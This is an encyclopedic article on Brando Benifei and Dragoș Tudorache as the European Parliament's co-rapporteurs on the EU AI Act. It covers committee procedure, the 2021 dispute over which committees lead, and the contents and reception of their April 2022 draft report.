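# Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache as the European Parliament's co-rapporteurs on the AI Act

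## What a rapporteur does, and who Benifei and Tudorache are

Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, were the European Parliament's co-rapporteurs on the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. As co-rapporteurs, they led Parliament's work on the bill. They wrote Parliament's first set of changes, bargained over them with the other parties, and then negotiated the final text with the EU's governments. Benifei is still a member of Parliament, while Tudorache left in 2024.

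The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes nearly all EU bills. Parliament and the Council then have to agree on the text. Voters elect Parliament's members (MEPs) directly, while the Council is made up of ministers from the member states' governments.

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It sorted AI systems by the risk posed by their use. The proposal would ban a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of live remote biometric identification, meaning cameras that identify people in public places by their faces or other bodily features. Companies could sell high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan, only if they met requirements on matters like data quality, documentation and human oversight. Transparency duties would apply to some other systems,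 so that people would know when they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The Commission left most remaining software alone.

### A bill's path through Parliament

Parliament does its detailed work in about twenty standing committees. Its President refers each proposal to one of them, the "committee responsible", which picks a rapporteur from its members or substitutes. The Rules of Procedure (European Parliament, 2023) make the rapporteur responsible for preparing the committee's report and presenting it to the full Parliament, but much of the rest of the role is set by custom.

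The rapporteur starts with a draft report, which is mostly a list of amendments to the Commission's text. It comes with an explanatory statement, which members don't vote on. The other committee members then table their own amendments. A contested bill can draw thousands (the AI Act drew more than 3,000), and many overlap or contradict each other, so voting on them one at a time would produce an incoherent text.

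Every other political group may name one MEP, called a shadow rapporteur, to follow the bill and negotiate for the group. The rapporteur and the shadows meet, usually many times, to write compromise amendments, each replacing several amendments on the same point. In *Top-down or bottom-up?*, Häge and Ringe (2020) used interviews with insiders and data from the 2009-2014 Parliament to study how groups choose their shadows. They found that MEPs mostly volunteer because the subject interests them. A rapporteur can therefore expect to negotiate with MEPs who know the subject and asked to work on the bill.

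The committee votes on the amendments and then on the whole report. Each member's final vote is on the public record. A quarter of the members must be present, and a tie normally counts as a rejection.

After that, Parliament needs a mandate to negotiate. The committee can decide by a majority of its members to open talks on the basis of its report. It has to announce this to the plenary (all MEPs together), and other MEPs have until the end of the following day to demand a vote there. Alternatively, the plenary votes on the amendments and adopts a position, which serves as the mandate.

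Parliament's talks with the Council and the Commission are called trilogues. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, a committee chair or vice-chair presides over it, and any political group can send its shadow rapporteur. If the negotiators reach a deal, the committee votes on it as a single package. The plenary normally does the same, so MEPs can only accept or reject the compromise unless a majority decides to reopen the amendments.

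### What the rapporteur controls, and what he doesn't

The rapporteur's biggest advantage is probably writing the first draft, because everyone else has to argue from it. If the rapporteur leaves a provision as the Commission wrote it, the provision stands unless someone else drafts a change and finds a majority for it. The rapporteur also runs the meetings with the shadow rapporteurs, and so in practice decides which articles the groups tackle early and which they leave until the end. In trilogue, the rapporteur speaks for Parliament.

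But a rapporteur has only one vote in a committee of several dozen people. The committee can set a deadline for the draft and appoint someone else if the rapporteur misses it. It can also refuse to vote and require a new draft "taking account of as many of the amendments as possible". A rapporteur has very little power without the support of the shadows. They attend the trilogues, and the negotiators have to report back to the committee afterwards. Häge and Ringe cite a study by Judge and Earnshaw of a case in which a coalition of shadows pushed aside a stubborn rapporteur during talks with the Council.

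Benifei and Tudorache also had to agree with each other. When two committees lead a bill together, each names its own rapporteur, but the two rapporteurs must produce a single draft, and the committees can use the powers of a lead committee only when they act jointly. Even when the two men agreed, they needed votes from other groups, because their own, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and the liberal Renew Europe, together held only about a third of Parliament's seats.

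### How the groups share out reports

A rapporteurship goes first to a political group and then to one of its members. Each group has a coordinator in every committee. In *Pulling the Strings*, Kaeding and Obholzer describe how coordinators meet in short closed sessions to assign reports to groups, then draw up voting instructions that their own members mostly follow. The coordinators usually assign reports by auction. Each group receives points in proportion to its size, and its coordinator spends them on the reports the group wants.

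The committee on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO), Benifei's committee on the AI Act, held one such session on 11 October 2021. Its coordinators gave S&D the report on the common phone charger bill, which amended the radio equipment directive, for 2 points. Renew took an opinion on a digital policy programme, a bill that another committee was leading, for half a point. The European Parliament's *Protokols* (2021), the Latvian edition of the committee's minutes, lists both figures. The report took four times as many points as the opinion, which gives some idea of how much MEPs value writing the first draft.

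Once a political group has won a report, its coordinator chooses the rapporteur. LSE's *Discretion and agency loss* (2019), a study of the 2009-2014 Parliament, found that coordinators tend to pick rapporteurs whose views on European integration are close to those of the coordinator's own national party. Nationality has also mattered. Kaeding and Obholzer cite research on the 2004-2009 term in which members from newer member states were less likely to become rapporteur than equally senior colleagues from older ones. Tudorache, a Romanian in his first term, became co-rapporteur on a bill that five committees wanted, so either that bias had faded by 2021 or he was an exception.

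The auction is a custom, and groups sometimes depart from it. Parliament's rules require only that coordinators prepare the appointment of rapporteurs by consensus or by a large majority, and that the committee votes if anyone objects. In November 2025, Paolo Borchia, an MEP from the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, complained that the research committee had bypassed the auction for two big funding bills, according to Science|Business' *Controversy erupts over how rapporteurs for FP10 and the European Competitiveness Fund*.

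### Ranks of involvement

Committees that don't lead a bill can still have a part in it, and how large a part depends on their formal rank. Under the rules of the 2019-2024 Parliament the ranks worked like this:

| Rank | Part in the work | Fate of the committee's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion (Rule 56) | Its chair and rapporteur may attend the lead committee's meetings on the bill as advisers | The lead committee votes on them; if it rejects them, the opinion committee cannot take them to plenary |
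| Association with shared competence (Rule 57) | It agrees the timetable with the lead committee, and the rapporteurs try to align their texts | The lead committee votes on them; if it rejects them, the associated committee can table them in plenary |
| Association with exclusive competence (Rule 57) | As for shared competence | The lead committee must accept them without a vote |
| Joint lead (Rule 58) | Its rapporteur co-writes the single draft report | The lead committees examine all amendments together and hold a joint vote |

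A committee could hold shared competence over some articles of a bill and exclusive competence over others, so chairs negotiated article by article. Joint lead was meant to be rare, and the Conference of Presidents (Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups) could grant it only for a question of major importance that belonged "indissociably" to several committees.

IMCO had itself been refused a larger role on the Data Governance Act, a 2020 bill about sharing data. It asked the industry committee, ITRE, for association with exclusive and shared competences, and ITRE refused. IMCO then asked for an informal halfway rank, "Rule 56+". ITRE refused that too, offering an ordinary opinion with a seat at the shadows' meetings until ITRE adopted its report. According to the European Parliament minutes, ITRE's rapporteur liked IMCO's contribution and decided to keep inviting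 its rapporteur, even to the trilogues. A committee with only an opinion had no right to such invitations and depended on the lead rapporteur's goodwill.

On the AI Act, IMCO shared the lead with the committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE), after a dispute that lasted much of 2021. A committee in LIBE's position would have fewer options today. Mańko (2024) explains in *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure* that Parliament abolished association in July 2024 but kept the joint procedure, now Rule 59, for two or three committees. If more than three have an equal claim, Parliament can, as a last resort, set up a temporary committee for that one bill.

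### The two men before the bill

Tudorache had the more visible record on AI. He began his career as a judge in Romania in 1997, according to a biography on the OECD's AI site (*Dragoș Tudorache*), and later served as the country's interior minister. In September 2020, a little over a year after he entered Parliament, MEPs elected him by acclamation to chair the new Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA).

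AIDA had 33 members and studied AI's effect on the EU economy, from jobs and health to farming and defence. It could make recommendations, but it had no bill to write and, as a special committee, could not send opinions to other committees. Chairing it gave Tudorache a platform and a head start on the subject. In the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*, he said his first priority was AI that respects citizens' rights and removes bias while letting business thrive. He also wanted "AI diplomacy" with countries that shared Europe's values.

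Parliament was already asking for a law at that point. In the autumn of 2020 its legal affairs committee adopted reports on AI ethics and liability, both centred on stricter rules for high-risk uses. Tudorache's group backed that approach, and in Renew Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* he argued that trustworthy AI and economic growth reinforce each other. So MEPs were familiar with regulating by risk before the Commission made its proposal.

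Benifei had been an MEP since 2014 and led the Italian Democratic Party's delegation in Parliament while the bill was going through. He was not an officer of AIDA, whose Social Democrat vice-chairs were Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, from Finland, and Birgit Sippel, from Germany. He came to the AI Act through IMCO, and his first statements as co-rapporteur reflected that committee's concerns. In the European Parliament's January 2022 notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*, he promised to protect citizens and consumers and to help small firms and start-ups, arguing that safe products create trust and that trust gets people to use AI. Tudorache talked there about setting an example for the world and balancing fundamental rights against competitiveness. Although one was a Social Democrat and the other a liberal, their statements differed only in emphasis.

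### Since the Act passed

Benifei won another term in 2024. He and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, co-chair the working group through which IMCO and LIBE follow the Act's implementation and enforcement. In July 2025 the two welcomed the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a guide to help their makers comply with the Act. They accepted it as a compromise and a "first level of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, but worried about how it would work in practice.

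Four months later the Commission proposed to amend the Act itself. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that member states had been slow to designate enforcement authorities and that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right EPP, for IMCO and McNamara for LIBE, as Agence Europe reported in *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026). Benifei's Social Democrats, who had held one of the two rapporteurships on the original bill, now held neither. McNamara had earlier been open to delaying parts of the law, according to IAPP's *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur*. On 16 June 2026 Parliament voted to postpone parts of the Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial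 intelligence* (2026).

Benifei's other public positions that year were about gaps in protection. Six days before the vote, he warned about deepfakes as a tool of disinformation and called for an EU app that would let citizens take part in politics (Italpress, *IA, Benifei "Rischi per democrazia, serve app Ue per partecipazione cittadini"*, 2026). In October, Jahangir interviewed him for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) about the gaps the Commission left when it withdrew a planned AI liability directive, and about the case for a new European attempt. Another guest, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, counted Benifei among several MEPs who saw such gaps in recent incidents involving AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology, meanwhile insisted that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. None of this is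 a position on the postponement, since someone can want a liability law and still think companies need more time.

Tudorache's later career is harder to trace. In June 2024 Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024), relying on the news service Contexte, reported that he would head the AI safety unit in the Commission's new AI Office. The unit's job was to oversee the testing of the most powerful models, and the post would have been a natural next step for Tudorache, who had pushed hard for such an office during the negotiations. But it is doubtful that he ever took it up, because later hosts introduce him by the offices he used to hold. *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents him as a former MEP and co-rapporteur and covers the AI Office's future and AI's energy use. Burcă, in *Dragoș Tudorache tells young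 people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with optimism*, calls him a former minister and former MEP, and reports a message close to the one he had brought to AIDA, that people should be hopeful about AI and have clear rules for it.

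## Deciding which committees lead: the dispute of 2021

For most of 2021 Parliament could not start work on the AI Act because five of its committees disagreed about who should lead. Parliament's President had given the bill to IMCO, Benifei's committee. LIBE, the civil liberties committee, wanted to lead jointly with IMCO. The committees on legal affairs (JURI) and on industry, research and energy (ITRE) each challenged IMCO's right to lead at all, and the culture and education committee (CULT) asked to be an associated committee.

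### From June to December

Parliament referred the bill to IMCO in plenary on 8 June 2021, seven weeks after the Commission published it. Anna Cavazzini, the German Green who chaired IMCO, answered the other committees' claims in a letter to the head of the Conference of Committee Chairs, the body that recommends how to settle such disputes. She asked for IMCO to keep the lead and offered the other committees the chance to give opinions or be associated committees, according to the European Parliament minutes of October 2021. The chairs concerned met online on 29 September but found no solution.

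On 8 October the Conference of Committee Chairs recommended that IMCO and JURI lead jointly, while LIBE would only be associated, with shared competence. Six days later Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported that the proposed solution seemed to be rekindling the conflict.

The final decision lay with the group leaders in the Conference of Presidents. IMCO first expected it on 18 November, according to the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2021), the Danish edition of the committee's minutes for 8 November. The date slipped to 1 December, and that day the group leaders chose IMCO and LIBE. The European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022), the Finnish edition of IMCO's minutes for 25 January 2022, has the fullest record of the claims and outcomes:

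| Committee | What it asked for | Recommendation of 8 October | Decision of 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMCO | To keep the sole lead | Joint lead with JURI | Joint lead with LIBE |
| LIBE | Joint lead | Association, shared competence | Joint lead with IMCO |
| JURI | To challenge IMCO's lead | Joint lead with IMCO | Association, exclusive and shared competence |
| ITRE | To challenge IMCO's lead | Association, exclusive and shared competence | The same |
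| CULT | Association | Association, shared competence | The same |

ITRE and CULT got what the committee chairs had recommended. The group leaders changed only which committee would lead alongside IMCO, and gave JURI some exclusive competence as compensation.

### What each committee had to go on

IMCO's minutes list the claims but not the arguments for them. But the bill makes it fairly clear what each committee could cite in support.

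The bill's basic design supported IMCO's claim to lead. The Commission had modelled the bill on EU product safety law, with checks before sale and CE marking, the label that shows a product meets EU rules. Its main legal basis was Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, a single-market provision. IMCO was already leading on the machinery bill, which the Commission had presented together with the AI Act.

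LIBE could point to the bill's second legal basis, Article 16 on the protection of personal data, which the Commission needed for the rules on biometric identification. The bill also listed eight areas in which AI systems could count as high-risk. These included biometric identification, policing, and migration and border control, all of which LIBE usually handles. The October recommendation would have given LIBE a secondary role on facial recognition, which the European Parliament's research service described as one of the most contentious issues in the bill.

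JURI had done much of the early work, including preparing Parliament's 2020 requests for laws on AI ethics and on liability for damage caused by AI. But the Commission had left liability for separate legislation, which removed much of JURI's claim to lead. Its remaining claim rested on one high-risk area, the administration of justice, and a general interest in how the law was written.

ITRE's strongest claim was to the part of the bill on innovation, which would let companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision and give some help to small firms. This justified involving ITRE but was a rather weak reason for it to take over the whole bill. CULT, which was responsible for education, another of the eight high-risk areas, asked for less.

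The committees were not motivated by expertise alone. Table.Media's *Apéro* (2021), a column published five days before the decision, called "Who negotiates what?" probably one of the most important questions in Parliament. It argued that a report brings profile and power, and that the people with the relevant knowledge often lose out. IMCO was as ambitious as its rivals. While it defended its sole lead on the AI Act, it was asking the trade committee for a joint lead on a bill about foreign subsidies and telling the employment committee that an ordinary opinion on the machinery bill would be enough.

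### Why did the group leaders overrule the chairs?

There is no public explanation. IMCO's minutes contain the decision without a reason.

The Conference of Presidents overruled the committee chairs on the AI Act, but it usually accepted their advice that autumn. On 20 October it followed their recommendation in settling the foreign subsidies dispute. On 25 November it endorsed two more of their recommendations, on machinery and consumer credit, according to the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2021) for 1 December. In both of those cases IMCO kept the lead and the committee challenging it got an ordinary opinion.

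One possible reason is that LIBE had the better claim. The bill's two legal bases closely matched IMCO and LIBE, and JURI had no equivalent. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the committee chairs had reached the opposite conclusion about the same bill in October.

Party politics may explain more. Committee chairs divide territory between committees, but group leaders also care which group will hold the report. S&D had Benifei in IMCO whichever committee shared the lead. If that committee had been JURI, the centre-right EPP, Parliament's largest group, would have had a good chance of the second rapporteurship, since its MEP Axel Voss wanted JURI to lead and later took on the committee's opinion. LIBE shared the lead instead, and the post went to Renew. The delay from 18 November to 1 December would also fit bargaining between the groups. But this is a guess from the result,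 and no group leader is on record as reasoning this way.

### Who got the jobs

Benifei had been IMCO's rapporteur since June 2021. Parliament's research service gives only the month, but *Future EU Regulation on AI* (2021), from the valve and tap industry association CEIR, gives the date as 9 June, which would be one day after IMCO received the bill.

For the next half year, Benifei could read, meet people and prepare, but he could not be sure which committee he would be writing with, or whether IMCO would keep the bill. Five other groups had named their shadow rapporteurs in IMCO, including Deirdre Clune, from Ireland, for the EPP and Svenja Hahn, from Germany, for Renew. The research service's briefing of November 2021 therefore lists a complete negotiating team, with the word "provisional" next to the committee's name.

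The German internet industry association eco already listed Tudorache as LIBE's rapporteur in *Highlights from the Past Week*, its newsletter, when it covered the week in which LIBE got its half of the lead. He was an obvious candidate because he was chairing AIDA, Parliament's special committee on AI. He did both jobs until AIDA completed its work in March 2022.

The EPP, the largest group in Parliament, had neither rapporteurship. Voss was "somewhat unhappy" with the outcome, according to eco. The European Parliament's *Protokol* (2022), the Danish edition of JURI's minutes, records that on 10 January 2022 JURI's coordinators made him rapporteur for the committee's opinion. JURI had exclusive competence over articles on transparency, human oversight and codes of conduct, so the lead committees could not vote down its amendments to them. Human oversight was one of the central requirements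 for high-risk systems, so Voss could still have substantial influence on the bill if he found a majority in JURI.

Benifei, a substitute member of JURI, attended its first debate on the bill on 26 January. JURI had tried to take the lead on the bill from his own committee.

The EPP also got ITRE's opinion, which went to Eva Maydell, from Bulgaria. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) described this success as expected. By March 2022, rapporteurs were in place for all seven committees involved, according to the minutes of a joint hearing (European Parliament, 2022). Marcel Kolaja, of the Greens/EFA, was writing CULT's opinion. Susana Solís Pérez, of Renew, and Josianne Cutajar, of S&D, were writing ordinary opinions for the environment and transport committees respectively.

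IMCO's auction gives a rough idea of how much MEPs would have valued what the EPP got. At the coordinators' meeting of 25 January 2022, groups spent half a point on an ordinary opinion on a bill and one point on an opinion for which IMCO would seek association. The report on the common charger had taken two points a few months earlier. By that measure, the EPP's two associated opinions were worth about as much as one report. But the AI Act was a much more valuable file than the charger bill. Opinion rapporteurs also have no part in writing the first draft, so on most articles Voss and Maydell would have to amend a text that Benifei and Tudorache had written.

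### What the delay cost

The decision came 224 days, or just over seven months, after the Commission published its proposal. The committees' dispute accounts for only part of that time, because IMCO did not receive the bill until June, just under six months before the decision. IMCO and LIBE held their first joint debate on 25 January 2022, when MEPs questioned Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the bill, for two and a half hours, as reported in Table.Media's *European Parliament starts negotiations on AI regulation* (2022).

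Governments in the Council were already rewriting the bans, on which Parliament would later fight hardest, before Parliament had settled who could draft its reply. By the end of November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the governments' talks, had circulated a compromise text covering the first seven articles and the annexes. According to eco, this text extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, excluded national security from the law's scope and gave police more exceptions for biometric recognition.

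Ministers in the Council agreed their position on the bill on 6 December 2022, when they discussed it for the last time before negotiations with Parliament. Parliament adopted its own position about six months later, on 14 June 2023, according to EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD COM (2021) 206*. The committees' dispute had lasted almost exactly as long.

The dispute probably delayed the law by less than half a year. Some of the time fell in the summer break, Benifei would have needed a few months to write a draft in any case, and the later work on the amendments took much longer than the dispute. Still, trilogues can only begin when both Parliament and the Council have a position, and Parliament was slower to reach one, so any delay the dispute did cause likely pushed back the final law by about as much.

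The delay also meant that MEPs were still negotiating among themselves when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By luck, this gave them time to write rules for the models behind such chatbots into Parliament's position. If they had finished when the Council did, they would have had to improvise those rules during the trilogues.

Parliament saw the episode as a failure, or at least as something to avoid repeating. Similar disputes continued into 2022. In January, CULT asked for "at least" association on a bill about political advertising, and three days later it asked for a joint lead. JURI and IMCO disagreed with ITRE over the Chips Act, a semiconductor bill, until the Conference of Presidents confirmed ITRE's lead on 30 June, as reported in Agence Europe's *‘Chips Act’, European Parliament Conference of Presidents confirms Industry and Research Committee*. New rules followed that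 autumn, and Table.Media's October article about them, *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022), uses the AI Act as its opening example.

### The same question in 2025

The reform did not end such disputes. When the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, committees again disagreed about who should lead. This time Parliament settled the dispute within weeks. In *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 17 December that Parliament had confirmed the original arrangement, with IMCO and LIBE leading jointly.

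By 19 January 2026 the political groups had named Kokalari and McNamara as the new rapporteurs, according to Agence Europe. The groups' negotiators planned their last technical meeting for 13 March. Stieffatre's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* describes the negotiators' amendments, which covered more than the timetable. One would ban AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, but exempt systems with effective safeguards against it. Another would let sector-specific rules take precedence over the AI Act.

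The two committees adopted their joint position on 18 March, five days after the Council adopted its own, and sent it to a plenary vote planned for 26 March, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament voted for the postponement on 16 June, about seven months after the proposal. In 2021, Parliament had needed roughly that long just to choose its lead committees.

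The 2022 reform may have helped, but there are simpler explanations. The 2021 decision had set a precedent that Parliament only had to confirm in 2025. The amending bill was also far shorter than the original, and everyone faced a deadline because the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026.

In 2021 the EPP was limited to two opinions, but this time, through Kokalari, it helped write the first draft.

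## Writing a joint draft: the report of April 2022

Benifei and Tudorache limited their first draft to the points on which they said they "could easily agree". *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022) proposed 309 amendments over 161 pages. It left the Commission's text on police use of facial recognition unchanged and barely touched the definition of AI. It also added no rules for general-purpose AI and no duty to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. MEPs fought over these issues later, when other members proposed amendments.

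### Why they left the hard points out

The co-rapporteurs finished their text on 11 April 2022, according to IAPP, just over four months after their committees got the joint lead. That was fairly quick for two people from different parties and committees, although Benifei had been preparing since the previous June.

On 21 March, IMCO and LIBE held a three-hour joint hearing. The European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 21 mars 2022* (2022), the Swedish edition of the minutes, lists the speakers but not what they said. Two of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, were well known for their warnings about advanced AI. Lukas Klingholz came from the German digital industry association Bitkom, and Sarah Chander from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. The co-rapporteurs finished their draft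 only three weeks later, so the hearing probably did more to inform other MEPs than to shape the text.

There were good reasons to postpone the hard points. Each man could block the joint text, and a long argument over facial recognition could have held up hundreds of amendments that neither opposed. Both could also return to the subject after leaving it out of the draft. Benifei publicly favoured banning the technology in public places, and EDRi's *The European Parliament must go further to empower people* counted many of the shadow rapporteurs as supporters of a full ban. He could therefore hope to secure the ban through other MEPs' amendments.

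In doing so, the co-rapporteurs gave up part of the advantage of writing first. On facial recognition, the debate had to start from the Commission's limited ban. AlgorithmWatch's *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, a first reaction from an organization that monitors automated decision-making, called this a missed opportunity to close loopholes. The other political groups also learned little about where the co-rapporteurs might compromise.

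On balance, the choice to publish an incomplete draft seems sensible. According to IAPP, the committees planned to debate the draft on 11 May and hold the final vote on 9 November, and Parliament fell seven months behind that schedule. But a complete draft would have had to wait until many of the same arguments were settled, leaving MEPs with nothing to amend in the meantime.

The draft shows some signs of haste. Amendments 137 and 138 require, almost word for word, the same training for the people who oversee high-risk systems. Amendment 309 requires public authorities to publish a summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment they must carry out under the Act, but no article in the draft creates that duty. Perhaps an earlier version did, and the two men cut it when they couldn't agree on the details. Benifei told the committees on 11 May that he would ask for such an assessment, according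 to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*.

### Predictive policing: from high-risk to banned

They easily agreed on some major points. The boldest was a ban on predictive policing, which uses software to estimate who is likely to commit a crime.

The Commission had put such software on its high-risk list, Annex III, so police could use it if it met the requirements. Point 6(a) covered police systems that assess how likely a person is to offend, reoffend or become a victim of crime. Point 6(e) covered police systems that predict crimes from profiles of people, or from the personality traits or past criminal behaviour of people or groups.

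Benifei and Tudorache deleted both entries (Amendments 293 and 294) and moved most of their wording into Article 5, the list of banned practices (Amendment 76). They argued that predictive policing violates human dignity and the presumption of innocence and carries a particular risk of discrimination. They dropped the words "by law enforcement authorities", so the ban would have applied to private firms as well.

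Presumably through an oversight, the new ban did not mention systems that estimate who might become a victim, which point 6(a) had covered. Unless another entry covered them, the move would have taken those systems from high-risk to almost unregulated.

Chander, of EDRi, called the ban "a landmark step in European digital policy" but objected that it left out "place-based" systems, which predict in which neighbourhoods crimes will happen. A coalition of civil society groups made the same point in a joint statement, Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, which the European Disability Forum (EDF, 2022) dates to 4 May. The groups argued that these systems send police back to the areas they already watch most, because the software learns from old police records. They were more cautious than EDRi, writing that the ban would "arguably" not include such systems. That caution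 seems right, since the draft also banned predictions based on the past criminal behaviour of groups, and a court might have read this to cover a neighbourhood.

CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the draft on 22 April but warned against "blanket bans". It wanted the EU to ban only specific uses that clearly violate fundamental rights. The ban on predictive policing was one of the easier ones to defend by that test, because the co-rapporteurs argued for it entirely on fundamental rights grounds.

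The two committees kept the ban in their position of May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, and the plenary's text of June 2023 extended it to predictions based on a person's location. The ban in the final law is much narrower. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Police can still use other systems to assess the risk of offending, and these are back on the high-risk list, along with systems that assess the risk of becoming a victim.

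Because of the word "solely", a police force that combines a profile with other evidence can argue that the ban doesn't apply to it. The ban also generally doesn't cover place-based systems, because it concerns assessments of individual people. The final law is therefore a compromise between the Commission's proposal and the draft, and for many systems it is closer to the proposal.

### A longer high-risk list

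Benifei and Tudorache also added to the high-risk list:

- systems that parties, candidates or public authorities use to influence how people vote
- systems that count ballots
- systems that help decide who is eligible for health or life insurance
- systems that rank emergency patients by urgency
- systems used by children in ways that significantly affect their development, for instance through personalised teaching
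- systems that produce deepfakes of real people
- systems that write articles, novels or scientific papers which readers would take for human work

The Commission had exempted small companies that build credit-scoring systems for their own use. The co-rapporteurs removed this exemption, arguing that a biased score can harm people whatever the size of the provider.

Benifei and Tudorache insisted that high-risk did not mean undesirable, and that meeting the requirements would help a system succeed on the European market. CCIA wanted the category to follow a clear method and to cover only systems with a significant impact on fundamental rights, health or safety. The draft would instead have given the Commission more power to expand the category. The Commission's own proposal let it add new uses to the list only within the eight existing areas. Amendment 80 would have let it add whole new areas,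 and would have made a threat to the EU's values, such as democracy and the rule of law, a sufficient reason for an addition.

The civil society coalition liked this flexibility and wanted the same for the list of bans. It complained that the longer list added no biometric systems and nothing more on migration, such as border surveillance.

The co-rapporteurs wrote the entries on deepfakes and AI-written text seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they saw the problem early. They wanted makers of such systems to meet the full high-risk requirements as well as a duty of disclosure, because of the systems' "potential for deception". But this was a heavy burden for some of the uses it covered, and disclosure alone would deal with much of the deception. A program for writing novels could have faced the same rules on data, documentation and oversight as software that helps a judge apply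 the law. Most of the other entries concern decisions about people's lives or the safety of essential services, and a machine-written novel rarely affects either.

### Data and incidents

The Commission's text required the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". Companies had complained about this standard, which no large dataset meets. Amendment 96 turned the requirement into an aim. The data should be free of errors "to the best extent possible", given the state of the art, and as complete as possible. Benifei and Tudorache acknowledged that most of their clarifications about who is responsible for what responded to industry concerns. Under one of these, a customer could take on responsibility for the data by contract if the customer held the data and the provider only supplied the tools.

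The Commission's data rules would have let providers process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The co-rapporteurs deleted this permission because they didn't want the AI Act to become a separate legal basis for processing personal data. This change is harder to defend, because Amendment 95 required providers to detect and prevent bias, and it is difficult to check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing people's ethnicity. The final Act restored the permission with strict conditions.

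The two also shortened the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, to match EU data protection law. In the final Act the general deadline is 15 days again. They deleted a clause that let authorities approve an unchecked system in urgent cases, such as a threat to public security, arguing that a biased or inaccurate system could make an emergency worse. The coalition welcomed the deletion, but the final Act includes the clause.

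### Registration and complaints

The Commission had planned a public EU database in which providers would register their high-risk systems. People could use it to find out which systems existed, but not who was using them. Amendment 172 would also require public authorities to register a high-risk system before using it. Under Amendment 145, any organisation that used high-risk AI to help make decisions about people would have to tell them so.

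AlgorithmWatch had campaigned for a register of uses and welcomed the change, but objected that private companies would not have to register theirs. The coalition added that public authorities should register every AI system they use, whatever its level of risk. EDRi said it had "successfully pushed" for more duties on users of high-risk systems. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL 2022) announced on 5 May that Parliament had embraced many of its key amendments. The draft does contain much of what these groups had asked for, although campaign groups have an interest in presenting results as their own.

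The Commission's proposal gave people harmed by an AI system no way to complain under the Act itself. The draft added a chapter on remedies. Under Amendment 269, anyone who believed that a system had breached their health, safety or fundamental rights could complain to the national authority where they lived or worked, or where the breach took place. The authority would have three months to give a preliminary response and six months to decide. If it missed these deadlines, Amendment 270 would let the person take it to court.

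One of the draft's new recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a law) mentions compensation for direct damage, but none of its new articles provides for it. The coalition pointed to two other gaps. The draft gave people no right to an explanation of a decision, and public interest groups could not trigger an investigation themselves. Parliament later added a right to an explanation for high-risk systems but voted against letting such groups represent people in complaints, according to Liberties, a civil liberties organisation.

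### A new role for the Commission

The Commission's proposal left enforcement mostly to national authorities. Benifei and Tudorache wanted the Commission to be able to take over large cross-border cases, as it can under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They said this would address enforcement problems "observed in other governance setups". They gave no example, but critics often pointed to such problems in data protection law, where a few national authorities handle the complaints against most of the big technology companies.

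Amendment 259 gave the Commission three grounds for stepping in. The main one was a "widespread infringement", which in practice meant harm involving at least three member states. The Commission could also act if a system put at least 45 million people at risk, or if two or more member states (three in the explanatory statement) had failed to act on a suspected infringement. National authorities would then have to stop their own investigations. The Commission could inspect a company's premises, reverse engineer its system, impose fines and, if the company still didn't comply, ban the system.

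The coalition welcomed the effort to improve enforcement, especially a stronger and more independent AI Board, where national authorities would coordinate. The co-rapporteurs wanted the board to elect its own chair instead of having the Commission preside.

### How MEPs received it

MEPs mostly welcomed the draft when they debated it on 11 May, according to Agence Europe, though several warned against burdening innovation. Voss, JURI's rapporteur, asked colleagues to weigh the pros and cons to avoid hindering AI's development. Clune, the EPP's shadow rapporteur in IMCO, wanted another look at some definitions because industry and academics found them complicated. CCIA had asked for a narrower definition of AI so that the law would not accidentally cover traditional software. Tudorache defended the broad definition, arguing that a narrow one would let some AI escape oversight.

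### What became of the proposals

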